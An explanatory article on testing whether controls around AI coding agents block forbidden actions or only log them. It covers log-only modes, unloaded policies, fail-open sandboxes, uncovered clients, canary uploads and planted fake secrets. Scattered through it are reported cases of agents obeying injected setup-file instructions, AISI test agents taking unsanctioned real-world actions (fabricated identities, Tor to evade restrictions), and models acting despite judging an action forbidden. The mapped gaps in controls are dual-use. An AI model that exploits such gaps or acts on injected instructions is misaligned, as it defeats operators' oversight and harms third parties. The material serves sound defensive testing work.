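# Testing Whether AI Agent Controls Block Actions or Only Log Them

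## What a block is and what would prove one

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, which let it run code, edit files and send requests over a network. The model itself only writes text, including its requests to use tools. Each such request, together with its arguments, is a tool call. A surrounding program, the harness, reads each tool call and carries it out.

Companies that let agents work on their systems use controls, which are mechanisms outside the model meant to limit what an agent can do. A control blocks a forbidden action when it stops the action from taking effect. To prove a block, a test must show both that the action did not take effect and that the control was the cause.

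Suppose a company has a coding agent that fixes bugs in its repository, where its source code is stored. The agent may read the whole repository and run the tests. It may also connect to a short list of hosts, such as the company's code server and the registry that supplies its software packages, but it may not send data to any other host. GitHub's Copilot coding agent is much like this. It runs behind a firewall that by default allows connections to GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of package registries and similar sites. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning in the agent's proposed code change shows the address and the command that tried to reach it.

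An agent can attempt a forbidden upload without being malicious. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, describes how an invoice-processing agent on Microsoft's Foundry platform could do so because a document contains an unfamiliar upload link or a new helper library follows an unexpected URL.

### The kinds of control

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the operating system enforces the sandbox's file limits, so they apply to shell commands and every program those commands start, such as a package installer.

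Network rules limit which hosts the agent can contact. The Claude Code sandbox's only route to the internet is through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy restricts which domains a process can connect to and prompts the user about new ones. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that operators of its coding agent, Codex, can also limit requests to methods that fetch data, excluding those that normally send it, such as POST.

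File and credential permissions cover particular files, commands and keys. Claude Code checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches. The University of Vermont tells its users that the sandbox governs shell commands and everything they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files, which the permission rules govern. One way to protect a credential is to keep it away from the agent altogether. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a 2026 paper on checking agents' actions against written rules, describes a control that adds the credential to an approved web request on the server side.

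A guardrail checks a prompt, an output or a tool call against a policy. Guardrails for tool calls often run in a gateway, a relay between the harness and the servers that provide its tools.

Human approval makes the action wait until a person allows it. OpenAI separates this from the sandbox mode, which sets what Codex can technically do, while the approval policy sets when it must ask first. With Codex's optional auto-review feature, another agent reviews requests that would otherwise wait for a person. That reviewer is still a control because it is separate from the model requesting the action, but an operator who believes that a person checks every exception should find out whether the feature is on.

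### The path of one tool call

Suppose the coding agent reads setup notes in the repository that include an instruction to upload a configuration file to an outside host. The model complies by writing a call to the shell tool, with a command that posts the file to the unlisted host as the argument. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, because the call is only text.

The next step is the policy decision. In the design from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a monitor describes the action (its type, arguments and surrounding context) to a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules. If the engine returns "allow", the monitor releases the action to the tool. If it returns "deny", the monitor never releases the action, and the caller gets a message about the denial. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) credits the idea to Anderson's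 "reference monitor" of 1972 and adds a step in which the monitor suspends the call, works out what state the system would be in afterwards, and runs the tool only if the policy permits that state.

Deciding whether to allow an action and stopping it are separate steps, and different components can perform them. The component that lets an action through or stops it is the enforcement point. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this split on Amazon's agent platform, where a policy engine makes the decision and a gateway acts on it. If the operator has attached the engine in log-only mode, the gateway records the decision but does not enforce it.

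If the shell command gets through, a process starts and tries to open a connection. In a sandbox like Claude Code's, that connection goes through a proxy, a second enforcement point that checks whether the hostname is on the list. The forbidden action takes effect only if the proxy forwards the request and the file's contents reach the host.

Permission rules for shell commands match the text of the command. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program, since the same program can run in a form that the rule does not match. The proxy, by contrast, checks only the connection's destination, so the wording of the command makes no difference. The proxy is also outside the sandbox, which separates it from the agent. Without that separation, the agent could get around a "deny" by editing the rule. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions,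 assumes an agent that can request actions but cannot change the policy, alter the monitor or issue its own approvals.

No control can stop an action that never crosses its enforcement point. Imam notes, for example, that a tool list is not a network boundary. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) counted 15 routes by which an agent's actions can reach the world. They ran 15 test actions in one set-up that combined the harness's own permission checks with a gateway. The controls evaluated all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including direct network connections and file writes, took effect without any policy evaluation. GitHub documents a similar gap in its firewall, which covers processes the agent starts through its shell tool but not separate tool servers or processes started during setup. If a tool server made the upload in the running example, the file could therefore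 leave without any rule having failed.

### What each piece of evidence establishes

An operator who wants to know whether the upload was blocked has four things to look at. They run from weak to strong.

The weakest evidence is the policy file, which shows at most what somebody intended. Imam's sample policy for the invoice agent contains the words "Blocking" and "Deny", but its network mode is "Audit", a setting for watching calls before enforcement begins. A file can also contain a rule that has no effect. Claude Code accepts a "deny" rule that pairs its search tool with a folder, but Anthropic's documentation states that the rule does not stop the tool from searching that folder; the operator has to write it as a rule about reading. A file may also fail to load properly. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub's explanation for shipping a settings validator in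 September 2026: malformed or unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced." Finally, nobody may have written the requirement down, and *Agenra* points out that a monitor cannot enforce a missing rule.

A "deny" entry in a log establishes that the control was running, that the action reached it, and that the rule matched. It doesn't establish that the action was stopped, because a gateway in log-only mode can produce the same entry. Toyoda and colleagues treat every such record as a claim that still needs checking.

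An error returned to the agent shows that something went wrong, but not what. The proxy may have refused the connection, or the host may have been down, its name misspelled or its certificate out of date. Data may also have left despite the error. If an upload finishes but the connection times out while the agent's program waits for a reply, the agent gets an error even though the file reached the host.

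The strongest evidence of the four is a destination host that received nothing, because only this directly shows whether the action took effect. Someone must be able to observe the host, which is one reason Imam has readers replace the sample hostnames with hosts they own. Toyoda and colleagues instead monitor the machine where the action starts, using a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that records file and network operations whether or not a control evaluated them. They count an action as denied only if the control recorded a denial and the kernel's record has no trace of the action, so a recorded denial that failed to stop the action shows up as a finding.

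Even if nothing reaches the destination, the test doesn't show what stopped the action, and when there are several controls in a row, it doesn't show which one was responsible. If a permission rule refuses the shell command, the proxy never receives a request. The test is then good evidence about the permission rule but none about the proxy, which might be switched off.

A proven block also covers only one action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that handle transactions. Controls blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The result comes from a single study and needs replication. In the running example, the same thing would happen if the proxy blocked one host and the agent put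 the file somewhere else.

### Refusals, accidents and blocks

The unlisted host may receive nothing because the model declined to contact it, because the attempt failed for an unrelated reason, or because a control stopped it. Only the last is evidence that the control works. Here are the traces each case would leave in the running example, with a log-only rule for comparison.

| What happened | Tool call | Control's log | Agent receives | Unlisted host receives |
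|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined | None | No entry | Nothing | Nothing |
| The hostname did not exist | Made | "Allow", no entry, or "deny" from a log-only rule | An error | Nothing |
| The proxy stopped the request | Made | "Deny" | An error | Nothing |
| A log-only rule matched | Made | "Deny" | A normal reply | The file |

A log-only rule can look like a real block when the test hostname does not exist. The log shows a "deny", the agent gets an error and no request arrives anywhere, but the control stopped nothing. A tester who pastes in a placeholder hostname can produce this result by accident. Imam's walkthrough offers a way to avoid it. The tester uses real hosts, observes the calls in Audit mode, then switches to Enforced mode and tests both a permitted call and a deliberately denied one. If the denied host received the request under Audit but not under Enforced, and the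 permitted call still works, a dead host or a broken network is very unlikely to be the explanation.

A test that counts an agent's refusals as blocks would also overestimate the controls. An operator might ask the agent to upload the file, watch it decline, and conclude that the company's data is safe, even though the proxy played no part. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, warns about the reverse error. A model that stops because a tool returned an error has not recognised the action as unsafe, so evaluations that count this as a refusal overestimate the model's deliberate caution.

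A model's refusal can be hard to tell apart from a control's block. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, counts a turn as a refusal if the model writes a phrase of apology, inability or policy and makes no tool call, or if the model's provider reports that its content filter intervened. That count suits the paper's purpose, but for testing controls it mixes the model's own refusals with blocks by a guardrail, because the provider's filter sits outside the model. A control can also produce what looks like restraint by the model. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule that names a whole tool hides that tool from the model, so the model never attempts the call.

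A refusal shows only what one model did in one setting, and it may not carry over to another. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused in every text sample to stab a baby doll, but it attempted the stab in every trial when given the same list of objects and control of a robot.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on scenarios in which a tool call was possible but against policy. It found cases where a model correctly judged that the call should be blocked and still preferred to make it. The researchers then altered each model's internal state in a direction that reliably pushed its stated verdict towards "block". This moved the model's preference for the forbidden call only 1% to 4% as much as an equally large change aimed at the action itself. The result gives a reason to doubt that a model's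 correct verdict on an action will keep it from acting. It does not show how often deployed agents behave this way, because the experiment measured preferences among candidate actions in a simulated workspace.

The same doubt applies to instructions. A line in the prompt such as "never send data to unlisted hosts" may make the upload less likely, but no enforcement point would stop it. Anthropic's documentation states that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. Instructions also reach only the model. *AI Agent Governance* (Roy and Narang) describes a case from July 2026 in which a researcher intercepted the traffic of the coding tool Grok Build. The tool had been uploading whole repositories in the background, including files that the agent had been told not to read. The program around the model did the uploading, so it made no difference whether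 the model obeyed. According to the researcher's timeline, whole-repository uploads stopped on July 13 after a server-side change.

### What logs are good for

A log entry is weak evidence of a block, but logs have other uses. OpenAI (2026) describes how it uses them with its own Codex agents. Ordinary security software can detect that a process started or that something attempted a connection, but gives little indication of why. The Codex logs add the user's request, tool calls, approval decisions and network proxy results. When an alert comes in, an AI triage agent reads these records, and the security team reviews its analysis to distinguish expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs escalation. OpenAI also uses the logs for tuning, for instance to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts.

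In the running example, a "deny" entry for the upload would lead an investigator to the setup notes that caused the attempt, which is useful whether or not the file got out. If it did, the log may be the only way to find out what the file contained and where it went.

All of this depends on the log being intact. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of traces that would reveal tampering. An agent that can write to its own log can remove the entry about the upload, and an investigator would then have no reason to look for the upload.

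## How a control can record an action without stopping it

A control can record a forbidden upload and still let it through because an operator set the control only to log. The file can also get out because the rule never loaded, the control broke and let everything pass, or the agent was running somewhere the rule does not apply. Some monitoring systems check their records only after the action is over. Vendors document most of these cases in their manuals.

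### Two log-only switches

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, has two settings that can be set to LOG_ONLY. One applies to a single policy, which is either ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. The other applies to the whole policy engine, which an operator attaches to a gateway in either ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY mode.

Suppose the coding agent uses an upload tool through an AgentCore gateway. One ACTIVE policy permits the tool, which is necessary because the engine denies any request that no policy permits. The company adds a second policy that forbids uploads to unlisted hosts. This policy can override the first because a single "forbid" outweighs every "permit". An upload to an unlisted host then has four possible outcomes.

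| Engine mode | Mode of the forbidding policy | What happens to the upload |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE | ACTIVE | The gateway denies it |
| ENFORCE | LOG_ONLY | It goes ahead unless another ACTIVE policy denies it, and the logs show the match |
| LOG_ONLY | ACTIVE | It goes ahead, and the logs show a "deny" decision |
| LOG_ONLY | LOG_ONLY | It goes ahead, and the logs show the match |

The third row is the easiest to misread. According to AWS, the engine's mode takes precedence, so even an ACTIVE policy cannot deny anything under a LOG_ONLY engine. The operator sets the engine's mode in the gateway's configuration, so someone who reviews only the policies can miss it. The policy list can also be misread, because a policy's status and its enforcement mode are different fields. AWS's sample output includes a policy whose status is "ACTIVE" but whose enforcement mode is LOG_ONLY.

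Both settings enforce by default, so a rule on AgentCore only logs if someone changed a setting. That person may have left the team, or may have changed the engine's setting without telling the people who write the policies.

The option to log an action without blocking it is much older than AI agents. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs the accesses its policy would deny but still allows them. Administrators can turn it on for the whole machine or for one type of process. UiPath's agent platform treats Block and Log as separate guardrail actions. According to UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails*, the trace of a run records which action the guardrail took, what it detected and how severe it was. An operator can therefore identify detections that were only logged, which would not be possible if the trace recorded only "deny".

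A log-only setting can also apply to only part of a control. GitHub's local sandbox for Copilot, which restricts the agent's commands on a developer's own machine, has a "learning mode" on Windows. With the default value, "deny", the sandbox blocks and records forbidden access to files and processes. With "allow", it records the access but lets it happen, while network restrictions stay in force. A tester who tried only a network upload might see it fail and conclude that the sandbox was enforcing everything, even though the agent could still read forbidden files. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, Copilot limits this risk by accepting "allow" only through Windows device management and by letting a "deny" from any managed source override it.

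### What a log-only trial can tell an operator

AgentCore's LogOnlyDecisionFlips metric counts the requests on which a log-only policy would have changed the engine's decision if it had been ACTIVE. AWS treats it as the main signal for promoting a policy from LOG_ONLY to ACTIVE. If the count stays at zero, promotion will not block current traffic.

That is useful evidence about false blocks, which are legitimate actions that a control stops, but it doesn't show that the rule would stop the forbidden upload. The count is zero if no agent attempted such an upload during the trial, or if the company wrote the rule's condition so badly that it never matches. Another metric, LogOnlyMatches, counts the requests on which the rule fired. If the forbidding rule has matches but no flips, other policies are already denying those requests. If it has no matches, the operator can't tell a quiet period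 from a broken rule without deliberately attempting the upload.

A count of zero also depends on which other policies were active. The engine compares each log-only policy with the ACTIVE ones and ignores the other log-only ones. Suppose the company tries out two policies together. The first permits a new upload tool, and the second forbids that tool from sending files to unlisted hosts. While the first policy is log-only, the engine denies every call to the tool by default. The second policy can't change any of those decisions, so its count stays at zero. Once the company promotes the first policy, the second has calls to block, and some of them may be legitimate.

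The metric can also undercount, because the engine sometimes completes only part of a log-only evaluation, and the results for that request may then lack entries. AWS provides a third metric, LogOnlyEvalIncomplete, and suggests setting an alarm on it. A count of zero is unreliable if that alarm has gone off repeatedly over the same period.

A count above zero also needs interpreting, which means someone has to look at the requests behind it. When the engine is enforcing, each flip by a forbidding rule is a request that went ahead but that the rule would have denied. The request may have been ordinary work, in which case the trial prevented a false block, or it may have been the upload that the company wanted to stop.

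Log-only trials are easiest to justify for guardrails that produce a score. In AWS's example, a guardrail scores messages for violent content, and a policy forbids those that score above 0.7. A threshold that is too low blocks legitimate requests, and one that is too high may let threats through. The right threshold depends on traffic the operator hasn't seen yet, so AWS recommends running the policy in LOG_ONLY for days or weeks and collecting the scores.

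If the operator has a set of prompts already labelled benign or malicious, they can then calculate precision (the share of flagged prompts that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious prompts that the guardrail flags) at each threshold. Without labels, AWS suggests sampling prompts with high scores (0.8 to 1.0), low scores (0 to 0.2) and ambiguous scores (0.4 to 0.7), and classifying them by hand. In the example, the operator sets the threshold to 0.65 and promotes the policy in the same command. If the operator had enforced their first guess, its false blocks would have stopped users' work before the operator learned of them.

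Real traffic is better for finding false blocks than for finding missed attacks, because most companies' ordinary traffic contains few attacks. A threshold chosen using a quiet month's traffic may look excellent and still let through the first serious attack. The labelled set can reveal missed attacks, provided it resembles what attackers send.

A trial may never end, because AWS's procedure relies on an operator to promote the policy, and the forbidden uploads continue until someone does. The same command can also demote an enforced policy to LOG_ONLY, which AWS presents as a way to stop enforcing a policy while continuing to observe it. Demotion is useful when a rule is disrupting someone's work, but it is easy to forget once the complaints stop. The dashboards look much the same in both modes because the rule still matches requests and produces records.

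A promoted rule also takes a few seconds to reach the part of the system that evaluates requests. A tester who tries the forbidden upload immediately after promoting the rule may see the upload succeed because the old mode still applies.

### Policies that never load

A rule in a log-only trial is at least running, while a policy that never loads has no effect on the agent.

GitHub's managed settings for Copilot have several steps at which a control can record an action without stopping it. An enterprise writes its rules in a file called managed-settings.json and stores it in a designated repository. Copilot then downloads the file and applies it on developers' machines. The first governance rule, released in June 2026, stops Copilot's command-line tool and the VS Code editor from automatically skipping permission prompts, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass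 permission controls* (2026). Later additions include rules on which commands, files and network addresses the agent may use, and a requirement to run the local sandbox.

The file itself can be wrong, which is why GitHub shipped its settings validator on 25 September 2026. A reasonable setting can also be unsupported, like the list of permitted hosts in the running example. In Copilot's command-line tool, the sandbox accepts lists of allowed and blocked hosts from a user's own settings or from device management, the software that companies use to configure their machines, but not from the file that Copilot downloads from GitHub's server. A company could put a sensible list in that central file and have no host restriction in the sandbox.

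A correct file still has to reach the developer. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* explains that Copilot fetches the file when a user signs in and refreshes it every hour. The policy is tied to the user's licence, so a developer with licences from two organisations may need to select the right one in their billing settings before the company's policy applies. A company can instead install the file directly on its machines, but GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that a machine that does not receive the file is not restricted.

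In July, GitHub (2026) announced a third route, device management, which lets Copilot read the settings from the machine regardless of how the developer signs in. This covers developers who use a personal account on a company laptop, whom settings tied to the licence can miss, but it misses those who use a company account on a personal laptop.

Even a policy that has arrived may not apply to the session being tested. In the Copilot app, changes to the sandbox's file, network and credential rules take effect only in new sessions or after a restart, so an agent that is already running keeps the old rules. The app also shows a summary of the configured policy, but GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* says that this summary neither confirms that the sandbox is running nor shows every restriction that applies.

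Convective, a consultancy, recommends starting a fresh session after every change and checking the session's logs or settings view for the rules that actually loaded. This check is better than reading the file in the repository, although a loaded rule can still be in log-only mode or have no effect. Other vendors besides GitHub have this problem. Anthropic wrote its page on managed settings for Claude Code partly for administrators trying to find out why a setting isn't applying.

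### Controls that fail open

A control fails open if actions go ahead when it breaks, and fails closed if they don't. The two designs behave identically while the control works, so a test of a working control cannot distinguish them.

GitHub's local sandbox fails closed in at least one case. GitHub (2026) announced the sandbox for the Copilot app on 23 September 2026 and said that the sandboxed shell stops with an error, instead of running unsandboxed, if the operating system cannot enforce the requested policy. In the running example, the upload command would not start. On 7 October, GitHub (2026) made local sandboxing generally available in the app, the command-line tool and some VS Code sessions.

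None of this helps if the sandbox is off, which is the app's default unless the enterprise requires it. The app also accepts sandbox settings before checking whether the operating system can enforce them. It checks only when the first sandboxed shell starts, so a tester who sees no error on the settings screen can't yet tell whether the sandbox will work.

A centrally required sandbox does not always fail closed, because the effect of its "enabled" setting can depend on how the setting reaches the machine. If GitHub's server sends "enabled" to the command-line tool on an unsupported machine, the setting is not binding unless the company also turns on "failIfUnavailable". If "enabled" comes through device management or a local file, sandboxed commands fail on that machine. With both settings on, Copilot blocks the model as well as its tools until someone fixes the problem.

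If the sandbox failed closed, a developer whose Linux machine lacked a required package would have no agent. GitHub's options for downloading policies involve the same trade-off between enforcing a control and keeping developers working. Normally, the command-line tool and the app keep a copy of the policy for an hour and can use an older copy if a download fails. Developers can then keep working, but possibly under outdated rules. An enterprise can instead require a fresh download at every start. If that download fails, the command-line tool and the app restrict the affected operations, and VS Code blocks Copilot's features until a download succeeds, so developers need a network connection to begin.

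One setting bans skipping permission prompts. If an administrator gives it a value that the command-line tool does not recognise, the tool logs the problem and applies the ban anyway, so a spelling mistake there makes the policy stricter. Other settings may not handle invalid values this way.

An approval prompt can also undo a block that worked. By default, when the sandbox stops a command, the command-line tool can ask the user to approve a retry with broader access. On supported Windows machines, the retry first relaxes the restrictions on files and processes but keeps the network restrictions. If the command still fails, the tool can run it entirely outside the sandbox under the same approval. In the running example, the sandbox could block the upload and record the denial, but the upload could still succeed seconds later because a developer clicked "approve". The tool labels the second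 result "sandbox bypassed", but someone who searches the logs only for denials would count the upload as blocked.

An enterprise can forbid such retries with the "allowBypass" setting. If it requires the sandbox but leaves the bypass available, a developer can still turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session without changing the saved policy.

### Clients that the policy does not reach

People can use Copilot through several programs, called clients, which do not all apply the same rules. The managed settings file at first covered only VS Code and the command-line tool. When GitHub extended it to the Copilot app and to the cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers, it described any client outside the policy as a gap where someone could run a command that their company would normally gate. The controls on skipping prompts apply only to the interactive clients, not to the cloud agent.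 In September 2026, GitHub (2026) added enterprise-managed sandbox policies to its plugin for the JetBrains code editors.

Coverage also varies within a client. In VS Code, the detailed rules on commands, files and network addresses apply only to sessions that use a component called Agent Host. The local sandbox does not cover cloud sessions or sessions on a remote machine. Cloud sessions can run in two environments, which GitHub says currently support different settings. A developer who assigns an issue to Copilot gets one environment, while a session started elsewhere may get the other. The company's rule could therefore stop the upload when the developer types the request into a terminal but not when the developer assigns the same job on the website.

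Whether a host rule blocks a connection can also depend on the operating system. Copilot's sandbox applies host rules by sending traffic through a local proxy. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox prevents programs from bypassing the proxy. On Windows, it relies on programs to respect the proxy settings, so GitHub states that host rules give weaker protection against direct connections there. A successful block on a Mac therefore doesn't show that the same rule would block the connection on Windows.

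A control's rules can also contain exceptions. Enterprises can list the MCP servers (programs that supply tools to an agent) that Copilot may or may not use. The lists do not apply to servers that a repository defines in its own custom agent profiles, and GitHub's built-in servers are exempt from the deny list. For the custom profiles, GitHub suggests using the firewall to block the domains that a server needs to start. The firewall is a second control, which the enterprise would have to test separately.

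Convective advises listing every place where an agent can run and marking which ones the policy covers. It also warns about unset options. From 22 October 2026, Copilot features that an enterprise leaves unconfigured, including MCP servers, follow the enterprise's global default, so a feature that an administrator never looked at may be on with no rule written for it.

### Monitoring that acts after the event

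Monitoring can work as designed without stopping any actions, because it checks the record of them only after they happen. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how long the delay between an action and its review can be.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 that ran seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

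AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly to measure what a capable attacker could do. It had also switched off the model developers' misuse filters. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and nobody had specifically told them not to use the internet in this way. No block had failed, so the incident is not evidence of how well AISI's sandbox or network rules resist an agent.

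The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. The response was quick, but some of the activity was by then up to three days old.

The alarm was also partly luck. One agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the monitoring detected the unusual traffic, not the attempt to deceive a maintainer. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued longer. AISI compiled the full list of 19 actions only afterwards, through automated scans of the transcripts and expert review. It concluded that monitoring built to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now adding such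 monitoring along with finer network controls.

An operator cannot apply the rate of 10 runs in 122 to other agents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, most of which belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope.

Anthropic changed its practice after this incident and three others in which a misconfigured test environment had given its models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such reviews find problems late, and they can miss a problem entirely if its transcript is not in the sample.

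Anthropic has since deployed a classifier in its internal cybersecurity evaluations that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI's monitoring had no such check between the model's request and the tool.

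That classifier might not have caught what happened at AISI, where internet access was expected. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to give a monitor the permitted scope of the exercise and to end any run that goes outside it, which would suit that case better. Such a monitor may let the first forbidden action through, but it can prevent the next one. This matters because the attempt on the open-source project took many steps.

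A real-time classifier still needs testing. It can miss attempts, and a description of its design does not show how often. Anyone who copies the design also has to decide whether tool calls go ahead when the classifier is down.

A delay does less harm if someone can undo the action. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left on the site. In the running example, if an alert arrives after the upload, the company can use it to identify which passwords to change, but can't bring the file back.

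## Attempting a harmless forbidden action, and planting fake secrets

To find out in advance whether a control would stop the upload, an operator can attempt it with a file whose exposure would do no harm. A deliberate, harmless attempt at a forbidden action like this is a canary test. It shows things the operator can't learn from the policy file or the settings screen, such as whether the rule loaded and whether it is in log-only mode.

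### The steps of a canary test

The tester starts by stating the rule in one sentence. In the running example, the agent may send data only to the hosts on the list. The test action must break this rule but do no damage if it succeeds. One such action is sending a small text file containing a made-up phrase to a web server that the company owns but has left off the list. A stranger's server would be a poor choice because the tester couldn't see what arrived there.

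Before involving the agent, the tester sends the file to that server from an ordinary computer outside the sandbox and confirms that it arrives. Otherwise a misspelled hostname or a dead server could look like a block.

The tester then makes the attempt using the same machine, account, kind of session and tool as the agent. A command typed into the tester's own terminal may run outside the sandbox, even on the same laptop. The tester can ask the agent to make the attempt, but the model may decline. Some harnesses let the tester send a fixed tool call without a model choosing it. This avoids refusals, but it only tests the agent's controls if the call goes through the same enforcement points as the agent's own calls.

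The tester next tries a permitted action, which must succeed. It should differ from the forbidden action only in what the rule restricts. For a rule about hosts, the tester sends the same file with the same tool to an allowed host. If the permitted action were a download instead, a control that blocked every upload would produce the same results as a working list of allowed hosts.

| Upload to the unlisted host | Same upload to a listed host | What the tester can conclude |
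|---|---|---|
| Does not arrive | Arrives | Something stopped the forbidden upload, and the log should identify which control |
| Does not arrive | Does not arrive | Nothing yet, because the network or the tool may be broken, or a control may be stopping all uploads |
| Arrives | Arrives | No control stopped the upload; a "deny" in the log suggests a log-only rule or a retry outside the sandbox |
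| Arrives | Does not arrive | No control stopped the upload, and the permitted route has a fault of its own |

The tester fills in the table from the two servers' records, not from what the agent reports, and compares the result with the control's log. Waiting a while first helps, because some software sends data in the background after the agent finishes its reply.

To test the proxy, the tester needs an upload that the permission rules allow. The tester can stop the proxy in a test environment and repeat the upload to learn whether the proxy fails open or closed.

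To test a rule against reading a folder, the tester puts a worthless file in that folder, asks for its contents and checks whether they come back. To test a rule against deletion, the tester asks for the worthless file to be deleted and checks that it is still there. If an action requires human approval, the tester should decline the request and confirm that the action did not happen.

### The EICAR test file

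Antivirus software has had a standard test of this kind for decades, called the EICAR test file. The European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR) developed it with another organization of antivirus researchers. The file is 68 characters of text that also form a valid program for the old DOS operating system, and the program only displays a short message. Antivirus makers agreed that their products would react to the file as they would to a virus, so an administrator can test a scanner without handling real malware.

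A reaction shows that the scanner is running and examining files in that place. The administrator can put the file in an email attachment, a compressed archive or a shared folder to find places the scanner doesn't check. The test also shows what the scanner does after it detects something. If it raises an alert but leaves the file where anyone can open it, the scanner is in effect in log-only mode.

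The file doesn't show whether the scanner would catch a real virus. A scanner reacts to the file because the scanner's maker programmed it to detect that particular text, so a product that detected nothing else would still pass.

A canary upload is better evidence in this respect. The rule about hosts doesn't depend on what the file contains, so a harmless file tests the same rule as a stolen one. This advantage doesn't apply to guardrails that check content. A guardrail that looks for passwords in outgoing text should let a made-up phrase through, so its test needs something that looks like a password. Testers should also be careful with any test address that a vendor supplies. If the product blocks that address, its filter is on, but the company's own list may still not have loaded.

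### Docker's demonstration

Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, published an example of testing such rules on its blog on 25 November 2026. In the post, Roy and Narang set out to test Docker's network and file controls with a simple demonstration about a bank administrator. The demonstration extends an earlier walkthrough in which Roy ran Claude Code and a tool server inside a Docker sandbox. Roy began with outbound access blocked, allowed the endpoints the task needed, and then inspected requests to other destinations, including telemetry (usage data that software sends to its maker). Roy and Narang valued "seeing an actual request fail at the network boundary" in that exercise.

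Starting a canary test with everything blocked makes sense. The first attempt to reach an endpoint fails, the tester adds the endpoint to the allowlist, and the same attempt then succeeds. Since only the rule has changed, it probably explains the difference.

The vendor produced this example on its own product, in a set-up it chose. The example can show customers what a working block looks like, but they have to repeat the attempt on their own machines to learn whether the action is blocked there. Roy and Narang warn that a rule on one laptop may be missing on the next.

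They also warn about ignore files, which list files a program should skip. One part of the agent's software may obey the list while another uploads a listed file anyway. A tester who only asked the agent to read that file would see the attempt fail and miss the upload.

### Planted secrets and the Grok Build case

A planted secret is a fake credential or file whose appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. It can expose a route that nobody thought of, whereas a canary test checks a route the tester already has in mind. The tester can search captured network traffic for the secret, or plant a fake credential that raises an alert when a person or program tries to use it. The alert method misses a leak if nobody tries the credential.

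In July 2026, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab used the first method on Grok Build, an xAI coding tool that had been uploading whole repositories in the background. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes a throwaway repository in which every file, including one of fake passwords and keys, contained a unique marker. The researcher ran the tool on their own machine and sent its traffic through a proxy that recorded each request, its size and the server's response. Any marker in the traffic identified the file it came from.

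When the agent read the file of fake secrets, the secrets left the machine unredacted, both in the request to the model and in an archive of the session that the tool uploaded to storage. Their presence in the request is less surprising because, as cereblab concedes, any cloud coding agent has to send code to its server to work on it.

In a control run, the researcher told the agent to reply "OK" and read no files. The marker from an unread file did not appear in any request to the model. Someone who saw only this result could have concluded that unread files stay on the machine.

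The amount of data sent over the storage route suggested otherwise. In a test with a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never read, requests to the model totaled 192 KB, while storage uploads had reached 5.1 GiB when the researcher stopped the capture. These totals didn't show which files had been uploaded, so the researcher planted a marker in a file in a real codebase, again told the agent to read nothing, and captured the upload. It was a Git bundle, an archive of a repository's tracked files and their history. Unpacking it restored the repository, including the file that the agent had been told not to open, with its marker intact. A second, unrelated codebase gave the same result.

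The researcher's mistakes are useful to anyone planning a similar test. The researcher initially concluded that the large uploads failed and never left the machine, because a network reading for a single process showed less than 1 MB going out. That reading missed a separate upload process and transfers that went directly to Google's storage, and cereblab retracted the claim. An earlier draft had also treated the emptying of the tool's upload queue as proof that uploads succeeded. The researcher withdrew that too, because the queue empties whether an upload succeeds or the tool drops it.

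Compression can also hide a planted secret. The researcher had to decompress the session archive to find the markers in it, and at first could not open the repository upload to check for one particular file. Finding no marker in captured traffic is therefore only weak evidence that no secret left, until the tester has unpacked all the outgoing data.

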